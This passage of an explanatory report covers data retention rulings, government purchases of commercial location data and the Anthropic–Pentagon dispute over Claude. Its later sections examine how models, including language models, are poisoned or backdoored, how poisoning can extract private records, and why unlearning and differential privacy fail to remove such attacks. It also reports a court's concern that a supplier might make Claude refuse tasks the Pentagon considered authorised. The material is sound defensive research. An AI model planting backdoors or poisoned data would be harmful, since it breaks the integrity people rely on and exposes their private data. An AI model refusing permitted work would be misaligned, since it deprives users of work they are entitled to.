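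The CJEU ruled that authorities may keep all passengers' records for six months. After that, they may keep only the records of passengers for whom objective evidence suggests a risk of terrorism or serious crime, for up to five years in total.

Europol, the EU's police agency, resisted a similar limit. National police forces had been sending it datasets too large to sort immediately, such as the contents of seized devices and intercepted messages. By law, Europol could analyse only data about certain groups, including suspects, their contacts, victims, witnesses and informants. It kept the unsorted data, sometimes for years, although some of it was probably about people with no established link to crime.

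The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, began an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in 2020. Europol then labelled the unsorted datasets, restricted access to them and introduced quarterly reviews, but refused to set a deadline. In a decision sent to Europol in January 2022, the EDPS (2022) ordered the agency to sort new data within six months and existing data within a year, and to delete whatever remained unsorted. Until then, Europol could use the data only for sorting. If it deleted data it had already shared, it also had to inform the recipients.

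Europol replied that its support for investigations often lasts longer than six months, according to Arab News' *Europol told to erase data on individuals not linked to crime*. EU Home Affairs Commissioner Ylva Johansson called the order's potential risk "huge", as IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) reports.

Amendments to the Europol Regulation that took effect on 28 June 2022 allow Europol to spend up to 18 months sorting such data, or three years in justified cases, and to keep data for a specific investigation for as long as it supports that investigation. They also let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process datasets it already held. In *Amended Europol Regulation weakens data protection supervision* (2022), the EDPS objected that this would make its deletion order ineffective and doubted that the retroactive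 rule was lawful.

The supervisor challenged the retroactive rule in court, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding whether the rule was lawful, because it held that the rule did not directly concern the supervisor. The supervisor appealed, and in May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that it did have the right to sue (Riehle 2025, *AG: EDPS Has Right to Act against Europol Regulation Amendments*). His opinion does not bind the judges. The question matters beyond Europol, because a supervisor's order has little effect if legislators can cancel it and the supervisor cannot contest their decision.

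### When relevance appears later

The agencies' best argument is that nobody can always tell in advance which data will matter. Suppose that three weeks after the final, police arrest a man for planning an attack on another stadium. His car was not on any list on match day, so the control room deleted its plate readings that night. If it had kept them, detectives could have checked whether he drove around the stadium where the final was held. Europol made the same point to the EDPS, arguing that new information can reveal that a person in an old dataset was a suspect's contact, and that criminal networks often operate for more than ten years.

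The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that Europol needed time to sort large datasets, but did not accept that the time limit should depend on the length of an investigation. Europol held the unsorted data only to find out whether it was allowed to analyse it, so the time limit had to fit that task. Otherwise, people with no known connection to a crime could stay in police files for a decade. The EDPS also warned that people in such files risk being wrongly linked to crime across the EU, because Europol shares and cross-checks data internationally.

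The courts also look for a current connection to crime. If possible future relevance were enough, it would justify keeping everything about everyone, because any record might become relevant one day. The passenger ruling allows six months for a connection to emerge, and the German judges ask what would justify collecting the data again today. Under either approach, the police could keep the records of a vehicle that had already raised a specific suspicion.

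Neither side in the Europol dispute had strong evidence for its time limit. The EDPS borrowed the six months from a rule on a comparable task, the initial check of whether data is relevant to Europol's work. The legal analogy is reasonable, but it does not show how long sorting takes. Europol's figure of ten years describes how long criminal networks last and does not show how often old, unsorted data helps to convict anyone. An agency could measure this by recording the age of the data behind each useful lead. If almost all useful leads came from data less than three months old, a short limit would lose few of them.

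The consequences of a mistake also differ. Deletion is final, while an agency can reduce the risks of keeping data by locking it away and restricting searches. However, the police may eventually notice that they have lost a lead, but people in a secret file seldom learn that it contains a false link, so they cannot correct it.

The *Policejní prezidium* judgment offers a possible compromise by allowing the police to store suspects' biometric and genetic data without a fixed maximum period, provided the law sets suitable intervals for review and each extension is strictly necessary. Regular reviews could also catch outdated or wrong records that would otherwise stay in use until a fixed deletion date. But while the police can feasibly review the files of several hundred suspects, they cannot review 60,000 spectators one by one, so automatic deletion is the more realistic safeguard for spectators.

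## Buying location and other commercial data

A data broker is a company that collects and sells information about people it has no dealings with. An agency that buys from a broker can get round the limits on its own collection, but it can rarely check where the data came from. After the football final, for example, the police may have to delete most of their number plate records the same night, while a broker may still be selling the positions of phones that were in the stadium.

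### From an app to an agency

Suppose a spectator opens a free weather app outside the stadium. The app has access to the phone's location because the spectator once agreed to share it. The location data can then leave the phone in two ways.

One way companies collect location data is through a software development kit, ready-made code that they supply and an app's developer builds into the app. The kit can send its maker the phone's position, the time and the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone without knowing its owner's name.

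Location data can also be collected through advertising auctions. Just before an advert appears, the app offers the space to an exchange, which sends many potential bidders a description of the phone, often including its identifier and location. Bidders receive this data even if they don't win the auction. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a think tank's study of intelligence services, notes that registering as a bidder is fairly easy and that an intelligence service could do so through a shell company.

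Brokers combine these records with others they buy from each other, then sell the result. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one broker with government customers collected over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance*. That is an average of one signal per phone every 85 minutes.

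A government can copy the data to its own computers or pay to search it on the seller's. At least three Hungarian intelligence services have done the latter since 2022, using Webloc, a search tool from the company Penlink. Access can be cheap. *Surveillance for Sale* (Chin, 2023) reports that the broker Fog Data Science sold US police the location histories of more than 250 million devices for under $10,000 a year.

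The records usually contain no names, but software can show where a phone is at night and during working hours, as a technologist explains in KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). A home and a workplace together often identify one person.

### Why a purchase needs no warrant

The US Supreme Court's *Carpenter* ruling required a warrant for a week of phone location history. In June 2026, the Court extended that rule to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, federal agencies argue that both rulings cover only data that the government compels a company to produce, so they need no warrant for data that a company sells voluntarily.

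An American participant in Interface's study explained that, under federal law, a company may give location data directly to the government only under a court order but may sell the same data to another company. That company can sell it to a broker, and the broker can sell it to the government.

Senator Tom Cotton defended such purchases at a hearing in March 2026, arguing that the FBI should be able to buy data that anyone else can buy if it helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader (FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI*). The argument is reasonable for information that people have published. It is weaker for a phone's movements, because the owner probably did not know they were for sale and because an advertiser who buys them, unlike the FBI, cannot arrest anyone. The German parliament's research service likewise concluded that a broker's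 willingness to sell does not make the purchase less intrusive.

Buying commercial data can be illegal. An internal report released in 2023 found that several parts of the US Department of Homeland Security had broken federal law when they bought phone location data. In the EU, the 2020 rulings on company data concerned orders to telecommunications companies, so it is doubtful whether they cover purchases, which involve no such order.

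### What overseers told Interface

Interface wanted to know whether the bodies that supervise intelligence services can supervise these purchases. It sent them a questionnaire and held a workshop in May 2025 with 12 bodies from 11 countries: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Ten delegations replied in writing, though not to every question.

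| Power or practice | Delegations |
|---|---|
| Can see logs of how the services process bought data | 9, and 1 on request |
| Can assess how the services test the data's integrity | 6 |
| An independent body helps to authorise purchases | 2 |
| Can order the deletion of bought data | 2 |
| Learns of each new contract | 1 |
| Can delay or stop a contract | 0 |
| Has audited the sharing of bought data | 0 |

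These numbers may understate the problem. Half the delegations first replied that at least some purchases needed prior authorisation, but most of them meant approval inside the government. One body that can see the logs has no software for analysing them. The participants also come from countries with relatively strong oversight. However, they answered as individuals, and because Interface kept the replies anonymous, nobody can check them against a particular country's law.

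Interface also compared the laws of four countries and found that none covers bought data from purchase to deletion. Since April 2025, British law has required a warrant, reviewed by a judicial commissioner, before a service searches certain personal datasets on a company's computers. But the government's code of practice does not apply this rule when a company employee does the search and reports the result. The Netherlands bases safeguards on how sensitive a dataset is, regardless of how the service obtained it, but has no specific legal basis for buying one. The United States relies mainly on internal government policy. In Germany, the parliament's research service found no law that clearly permits such purchases.

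Interface recommends that legislators set rules that apply before a service signs a purchase contract, and require warrants so that services cannot buy data to avoid the rules on other bulk data. Services should list every database they use, including those on a seller's computers. Overseers should have full access to systems and logs, and the power to demand information from the companies that sell the data. Some participants objected that services would turn to whatever very detailed rules left out, and that adversaries can buy the same data freely. Adversaries' access explains why services want the data, but does not justify buying it without supervision.

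### US policy and attempts at legislation

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) found in a report completed in January 2022 and declassified in June 2023 that commercially available information "clearly provides intelligence value" but could also enable blackmail and harassment. According to Chin, the report also found that some agencies lacked proper privacy rules and that ODNI did not know the full extent of the contracts across its 18 agencies.

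ODNI responded in May 2024 with the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a signed policy later replaced the framework, and ODNI amended that policy in February 2025. The policy still appears to be in force, because the US Space Force wrote its May 2026 *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) to comply with it.

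The framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data, such as data containing a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information. Just Security objects that each agency decides what is substantial and which safeguards to apply, and that the framework does not expressly classify location data as sensitive. The framework also does not forbid agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. Because it is an executive policy, it is easier to change than a law.

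The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In March 2026, about 130 organisations asked Congress to add a similar rule to the renewal of Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, but that law expired in June. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act is still pending.

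### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data was also part of the conflict that led the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

In a February statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

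The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It also argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces lawfully use their tools.

The Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. Scott's *Government AI is coming for your data* cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including location and browsing records. If both reports are correct, the Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still do what Anthropic objected to.

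The Pentagon has a strong argument about who should set the rules, because voters cannot remove a software supplier. But deferring to the law does not settle this dispute, which is about a gap in the law. A contract is a weak substitute for legislation because the government can choose another supplier. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for lawful operational use. One of them, OpenAI, had already published contract wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

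In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it exclude the company from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

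The majority in Washington found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases concern Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, so neither is likely to settle whether the government may buy and analyse the data.

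### The reliability of bought data

Advertisers can tolerate many errors, because showing a stadium advert to someone 5 km away costs almost nothing. The same error can make an innocent person a suspect. There seem to be no published measurements of how many points in bought location data are wrong, but the way the market works makes several kinds of error likely:

| Fault | How it can arise | Possible effect |
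|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | Several bidders record one auction, and brokers resell each other's data | One visit looks like several, or like independent confirmation |
| Invented | A seller pads a dataset to raise its price | The data shows phones that do not exist |
| Mislocated | Software guesses the position from an internet address | Many phones appear at one default point |
| Planted | An adversary feeds false positions into an app or an auction | A quiet building looks busy, or a busy one normal |

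When a search is for only a few people, even rare errors can make most of the results wrong. Suppose a dataset covers a million phones, 20 of which visited a suspected weapons store. If software wrongly places 0.01% of the phones at a default point beside the store, a search for visitors also returns 100 phones that were never there. Only 20 of the 120 results, or about 17%, are correct.

The choice of apps can skew the data even if every point is accurate. In 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. People who use such an app are more likely to appear in the data, and people who leave their phones at home do not appear at all, so a search for suspicious movements will tend to find more of the app's users.

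The buyer often cannot trace a location point back to a phone. Interface warns that the market obscures where data came from and what sellers did to it, which leaves agencies open to error and manipulation. One overseer doubted whether the services know enough about the origin of the data that companies process for them. Even a digital signature on the file would not prove that the phone was at the stadium.

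An agency could test a seller's data by carrying ordinary phones along known routes and checking whether they appear in the right places. This would measure errors and gaps for those phones but would not reveal false locations that someone had planted elsewhere in the data. The agency should therefore treat a bought location as a lead and confirm it with a source that does not depend on the advertising market.

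### The risk to the buyer's own staff

Commercial location data can also expose soldiers and intelligence officers, because they use weather apps too. Journalists from netzpolitik.org and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker, covering millions of people. According to a US Department of Justice memorandum cited by Interface, the journalists could build movement profiles of tens of thousands of security and military personnel, including details such as names, families and hobbies.

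A hostile intelligence service could look for phones that spend working hours at a known headquarters and track them to their owners' homes. It could use the data to blackmail or recruit the owners, or to learn when guards patrol a site. ODNI's 2024 framework lists foreign adversaries among the buyers of commercial data. An executive order from the same year aimed to keep Americans' bulk sensitive data from "countries of concern", but Interface points out that such measures do not address how governments' own purchases add to the risk.

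If an agency searches the data on the seller's computers, the seller may infer whom the agency is interested in. The British oversight body acknowledges that services therefore do not want to leave a record of their searches there, and that this can make it impossible to audit what they looked at. Copying the whole dataset to the agency's own computers hides the searches from the seller, but the agency then holds records of millions of people it has no interest in. It can delete the records of its own officers' phones from that copy, but not from the copies that other customers have bought.

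## Where privacy safeguards help and hinder data integrity

An agency that doesn't buy location data on millions of people doesn't have to protect it, delete it or work out which records are false. Collecting less data also gives an adversary fewer ways to plant false data. If each source independently has a 1% chance of carrying planted data in a given year, an agency with 200 sources has an 87% chance of taking in some that year, while one with 20 sources has an 18% chance. But an agency that drops a source may also lose a way to check the others.

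### Differential privacy as a defence against poison

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. It was originally meant to keep the output from revealing whether a particular person was in the data, but it equally limits the influence of a record planted by an attacker.

Let $M$ be a training procedure that adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $S$ be any set of models, for example all those that label a certain tank "truck". The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such $D$, $D'$ and $S$:

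$$P\big(M(D') \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D) \in S\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that mislabels the tank, one planted record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this to an attacker who changes $k$ records. They treat the attack as $k$ steps, from the clean data $D_0$ to the poisoned data $D_k$, with one changed record in each. Every step adds a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$:

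$$P\big(M(D_k) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon} P\big(M(D_{k-1}) \in S\big) \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} P\big(M(D_0) \in S\big)$$

For five records, the factor is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the probability of mislabelling the tank stays below 1.7%. For 250 records, the number that reliably made models produce gibberish in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. In the tank example, the limit on the probability exceeds 100% from 47 records onwards and so guarantees nothing. To give 250 records the same limit as five, the developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 and far more noise.

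An attack can fail even when the guarantee no longer rules it out. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of simple model with full knowledge of the data and the training method, but did less damage than the formula allows. The protection weakened as they poisoned more records, as the theory predicts.

For neural networks, the noise is usually added during training. For each example, the software calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss. It shortens every gradient above a fixed length, then adds random noise to the total. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, cites experiments in which poisoned examples had unusually long gradients that pointed in different directions from clean ones, so shortening the gradients and adding noise reduced the poison's effect. The formal guarantee is slightly looser than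 the one above because it adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side, as *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) sets out. Ma and colleagues show that this addition weakens the protection against poison.

The noise that differential privacy adds during training makes a model less accurate. Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, trained a small language model with different amounts of noise. With almost no noise, its loss on new text was 0.68, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 51%. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the loss was 4.77 and the probability 0.8%. That model was practically useless, yet an $\varepsilon$ of 10 still allows a single planted record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. Other models and larger datasets may lose less accuracy, but a guarantee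 against hundreds of poisoned records would have to be much stricter than those in this test.

The limit also applies to true records. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, adding an army's first five photos of a new launcher to the training data can raise the probability of getting a model that recognises the launcher by a factor of at most 1.65. Differential privacy therefore suits patterns that appear in thousands of records, such as traffic flows, better than rare objects.

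### Federated learning and hidden updates

Suppose the border agencies of three countries want a joint model that detects forged passports, but none of them may send its passport photos abroad. Federated learning lets them train it without sharing the photos:

1. A central server sends the current model to each agency.
2. Each agency trains the model on its own photos.
3. Each agency returns the changed parameters, called an update, and keeps the photos.
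4. The server averages the updates into a new model, and the process starts again.

If agency $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of all the photos and returns parameters $\theta_i$, the new model is:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

This keeps the photos at home, but not everything they contain. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, cite attacks that reconstruct training data from an update. Secure aggregation closes this gap by letting the server see only the sum. Each pair of agencies agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The table shows this for a single parameter and agencies with equal amounts of data. Agency C's honest update would have been 4, but it sends a poisoned value of 40:

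| Agency | True update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +17, +40 | 59 |
| B | 3 | −17, +8 | −6 |
| C | 40 | −40, −8 | −8 |
| Sum | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum and calculates an average of 15 instead of 3. A check of the original values, 2, 3 and 40, would have flagged agency C. The server receives only 59, −6 and −8, which don't reveal the problem and make agency A look like the outlier. Real systems also split the random numbers into shares held by the other participants, so the server can still recover the sum if one participant loses its connection. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop anyone from submitting a harmful update.

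Several defences work well if the server can see the updates. One is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In the example, it would discard 2 and 40 and keep 3. Another compares each update with one the server produces by training on a small set of trusted data. These defences are difficult to apply when the server cannot see the updates.

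Kasyap and colleagues divide the work between at least two servers and use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The participating agencies multiply their encrypted updates by the same secret random number. The servers calculate the differences between the updates and together decrypt only these differences. Because the secret number is positive, multiplying by it does not change the order of the differences, so the servers can find the extreme values without learning any agency's update. Each server also publishes a proof of its calculation for the others to check. As long as one server is honest, the updates stay private and cheating is detectable.

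In tests with an image classifier, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of the participants were malicious. The calculations were also much faster than in earlier systems, taking about one second for a model with 818,000 parameters, compared with 79 minutes in a system called RoFL. But one of the stricter filters, which compares every pair of updates, transferred 26 GB for 200 participants and a model of only 100,000 parameters. A language model with 13 billion parameters is about 16,000 times as large as the largest model in these tests.

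The accuracy results are better evidence of protection against sabotage than against backdoors. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't measure how often its trigger still worked. Like the filters for documents, filters for updates can discard the best evidence, such as the update from the only agency that has seen a new type of forgery.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes another approach, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Outsiders can verify that the server filtered the updates by the agreed rule, but they can't see the updates or tell which ones, or how many, it rejected. This protects the participants well, but an ally whose updates fail the filter every week would not show up in the public record.

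### How poison exposes other people's records

Privacy can fail even if every participant follows the encryption rules, because each still chooses its own training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can add records to a training set can use them to learn about other parties' records.

One of their attacks reveals whether a certain picture was in a model's training data, which can be sensitive. If a foreign service finds that a face recognition model trained on a photo of one of its undercover officers, it has reason to think that the officer's identity is known. The attacker adds records to the training data that leave the model undecided about the photo unless the real record is also there. The model's answer then shows whether it was. Adding copies of the photo would not help the attacker, because the model would then recognise the face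 in either case.

With eight poisoned pictures, 0.02% of the data, the attack identified 59% of the pictures in the training set, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases it mistook only 0.1% of other pictures for training pictures. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning had the greatest effect on the records that were previously best protected.

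Mamun and colleagues went further by targeting secrets the attacker had never seen, such as social security numbers. The attacker knew only the format of the records and added about 100 poisoned records for each secret. Across nine language models, 54–100% of the 100 targeted secrets then had a probability above 50% of being the model's answer, while scores on general tests hardly changed. The attack became weaker with 500 or 1,000 poisoned records per secret. In a federated version, one malicious participant out of ten could extract secrets that the others held.

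Differential privacy should prevent this, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. Mamun and colleagues argue that in practice it does not. They tried a second method on one secret number in the small model, which ranks possible numbers by how sharply the loss rises around each of them:

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Loss of the poisoned model on new text | Rank of the real number |
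|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | 51–100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 51–100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 6–50 |
| Infinite, some noise | 3.20 | 2–5 |
| Infinite, little noise | 1.90 | 1 |
| Infinite, almost no noise | 0.71 | 1 |

The real number ranked first only when $\varepsilon$ was infinite, a setting with no privacy guarantee, so the results do not refute differential privacy. But they show that a developer who adds only a little noise to keep the model useful, and calls it private, may not have protected anyone. Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, poisoning moved the number into the top 100, where it never appeared without poisoning.

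A model may already be poisoned when an agency gets it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites experiments in which attackers tampered with a general model so that it later leaked the private data someone else used to fine-tune it. An agency that adapts a downloaded model to its own files therefore has reason to check where the model came from, both to protect the model's integrity and to keep those files private.

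### Deletion and the evidence of an attack

Suppose a police force discovers a backdoor that an attacker planted in its vehicle detector 14 months ago. Investigators want the training pictures to find out who supplied the poisoned ones and which other models used them. But the pictures showed number plates and drivers, so the force deleted them after a year, as its retention rules require.

Finding only some of the manipulated training examples may not be enough to repair a model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained the model without the manipulated examples they had identified. The harmful effects came back even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the undetected poison is still in the data, so retraining plants the trigger again.

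An exception is a method that weakens the parameters most closely connected with the known poison. It removed one simple backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated data was known. Schoepf and Foster improved this method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But their version also needs some poisoned examples to start from, and the police force in this case has none.

The Law Enforcement Directive offers a partial solution by letting police restrict access to data instead of erasing it when they must keep it as evidence. This only works if someone suspects an attack before the deletion date. An agency could therefore run its backdoor tests shortly before each deletion, while it can still act on the results.

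It can also keep a record of the data after the data itself has gone:

| Log entry | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Batch number, supplier and date of arrival | Who delivered the data |
| List of models trained on each batch | Which other models may be affected |
| Test results before and after each batch | When the model's behaviour changed |
| Keyed hash of each file | Whether a suspicious file found elsewhere was in the training data |
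| Date of and reason for deletion | Whether an intruder or the ordinary rules removed the data |

Most of these entries contain nothing about the people in the pictures, although a log that names staff is personal data about those staff. But if the agency hashes number plates directly, anyone with the log can hash every possible plate and look for matches. A format with five letters and two digits has about 1.2 billion combinations, which a computer can test quickly. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops outsiders from doing this. The agency could still test guesses as long as it has the key, so the hashes probably remain personal data in its hands.

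The agency may be able to use these logs to trace the trouble to one supplier's batch in January, but it still needs the pictures to see what the trigger looks like. To retrain the model without that batch, it also needs the rest of the data.

### What a model keeps after deletion

Deleting a training record does not change a model that has already learned from it, because the record's influence remains in the model's parameters. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites legal scholars who argue that some models could themselves count as personal data, in which case a duty to erase may apply to them too. Retraining from scratch without the record is certain to remove its influence, but can take a great deal of computing. Machine unlearning tries to achieve the same result with less. If it worked, it would serve both privacy and integrity, because it could remove the influence of a person's data or of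 data supplied by an attacker.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions. They told each method exactly which examples were poisoned and allowed it up to 10% of the original training effort. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. The table shows some of the results for an image classifier with ten classes, after an attack that used 1,250 poisoned pictures to make it less accurate:

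| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training on the poisoned pictures | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

More training on clean pictures looks almost as good as full retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks that target particular pictures or leave hidden traces, even though the model's general accuracy recovered. Methods that worked on pictures also often failed on text, and vice versa.

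Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift the parameters much further than ordinary ones, so a short treatment can't undo the shift. The poisoned examples also shift the parameters in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects.

The usual test of unlearning, which checks whether an outsider can still tell that a record was in the training data, did not reveal the failure. Most of the methods did well on it. But when the researchers hid faint random noise in some pictures and used the methods to remove those pictures, they still found traces of the noise in the model. An inspector who relied on the usual test could therefore certify an incomplete deletion. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, recommends poison as a test because it shows whether the behaviour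 has gone, not only whether the model has stopped repeating certain text.

Deletion requests can be part of an attack. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker supplies poisoned pictures together with others that suppress their effect, so the backdoor stays inactive and tests find nothing. The attacker then asks for the suppressing pictures to be removed, and unlearning them activates the backdoor. *Hard to Forget* describes a different attack, in which carefully chosen data makes later deletions slow and computationally intensive. Few people can demand deletion from a secret file, but a data supplier or an allied agency might well withdraw a batch of data. An agency should therefore repeat its backdoor tests after every removal.

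Splitting the training data, as in the voting defence, reduces the work needed for true deletion. If 50 models are each trained on a different part of the data, removing a record means retraining only one of them, though the agency must still have the rest of that part to do so.

### Sensitive data for measuring bias

In the British test of police face searches, the laboratory could compare results across ethnic groups only because it knew each volunteer's ethnicity. A police force that removes ethnicity data to protect privacy can't repeat the comparison.

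EU law gives special protection to sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so testing for bias by sex or age needs only an ordinary legal basis. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, in force since July 2026. It replaces a rule that covered only suppliers of high-risk systems. Users of high-risk systems, and suppliers and users of other AI systems, may now also process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens in the patrol feedback loop.

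All of the following conditions apply, on top of ordinary data protection law:

| Condition | Likely effect on a bias test |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The agency has to rule out alternatives first |
| Limits on reuse, strong security and coded identities | Volunteers' photos must not end up in a search gallery |
| Strict access controls and a record of access | An inspector can later see who used the data |
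| No access for other parties | An outside laboratory may have to recruit its own volunteers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The next version of the software may need new test data |
| Written reasons why the sensitive data was strictly necessary | The justification can outlast the data |

The ban on access by others and the deletion rule protect the volunteers but make the results harder to check. Once the photos are deleted, nobody can repeat the test on them, and a software update can bring back a bias that was absent from an earlier version. Keeping a record of the method, the software version and the error counts for each group would at least make it possible to compare the results with those of a later test.

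Strict necessity should not mean the smallest possible sample, because an agency that collects too little data intrudes on the volunteers' privacy without learning what it needs to know. If a group's false positive rate is 5%, a test with 100 people from that group has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which may hide a large difference between groups. With 1,000 people, the margin is a little over 1 point.

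In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text does require strict necessity. The permission came first, however, and the act will not require suppliers of high-risk police systems to examine their data for bias until December 2027. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige the suppliers and users it newly covers to test for bias.

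The article is meant to satisfy the Law Enforcement Directive's requirement of a legal authorisation, so police can rely on it. An intelligence service or army can't rely on it for systems that the AI Act excludes, and needs a basis in national law instead. Without one, it may be allowed to run a face search on a whole population but not to record the ethnic data needed to see which groups the search gets wrong.
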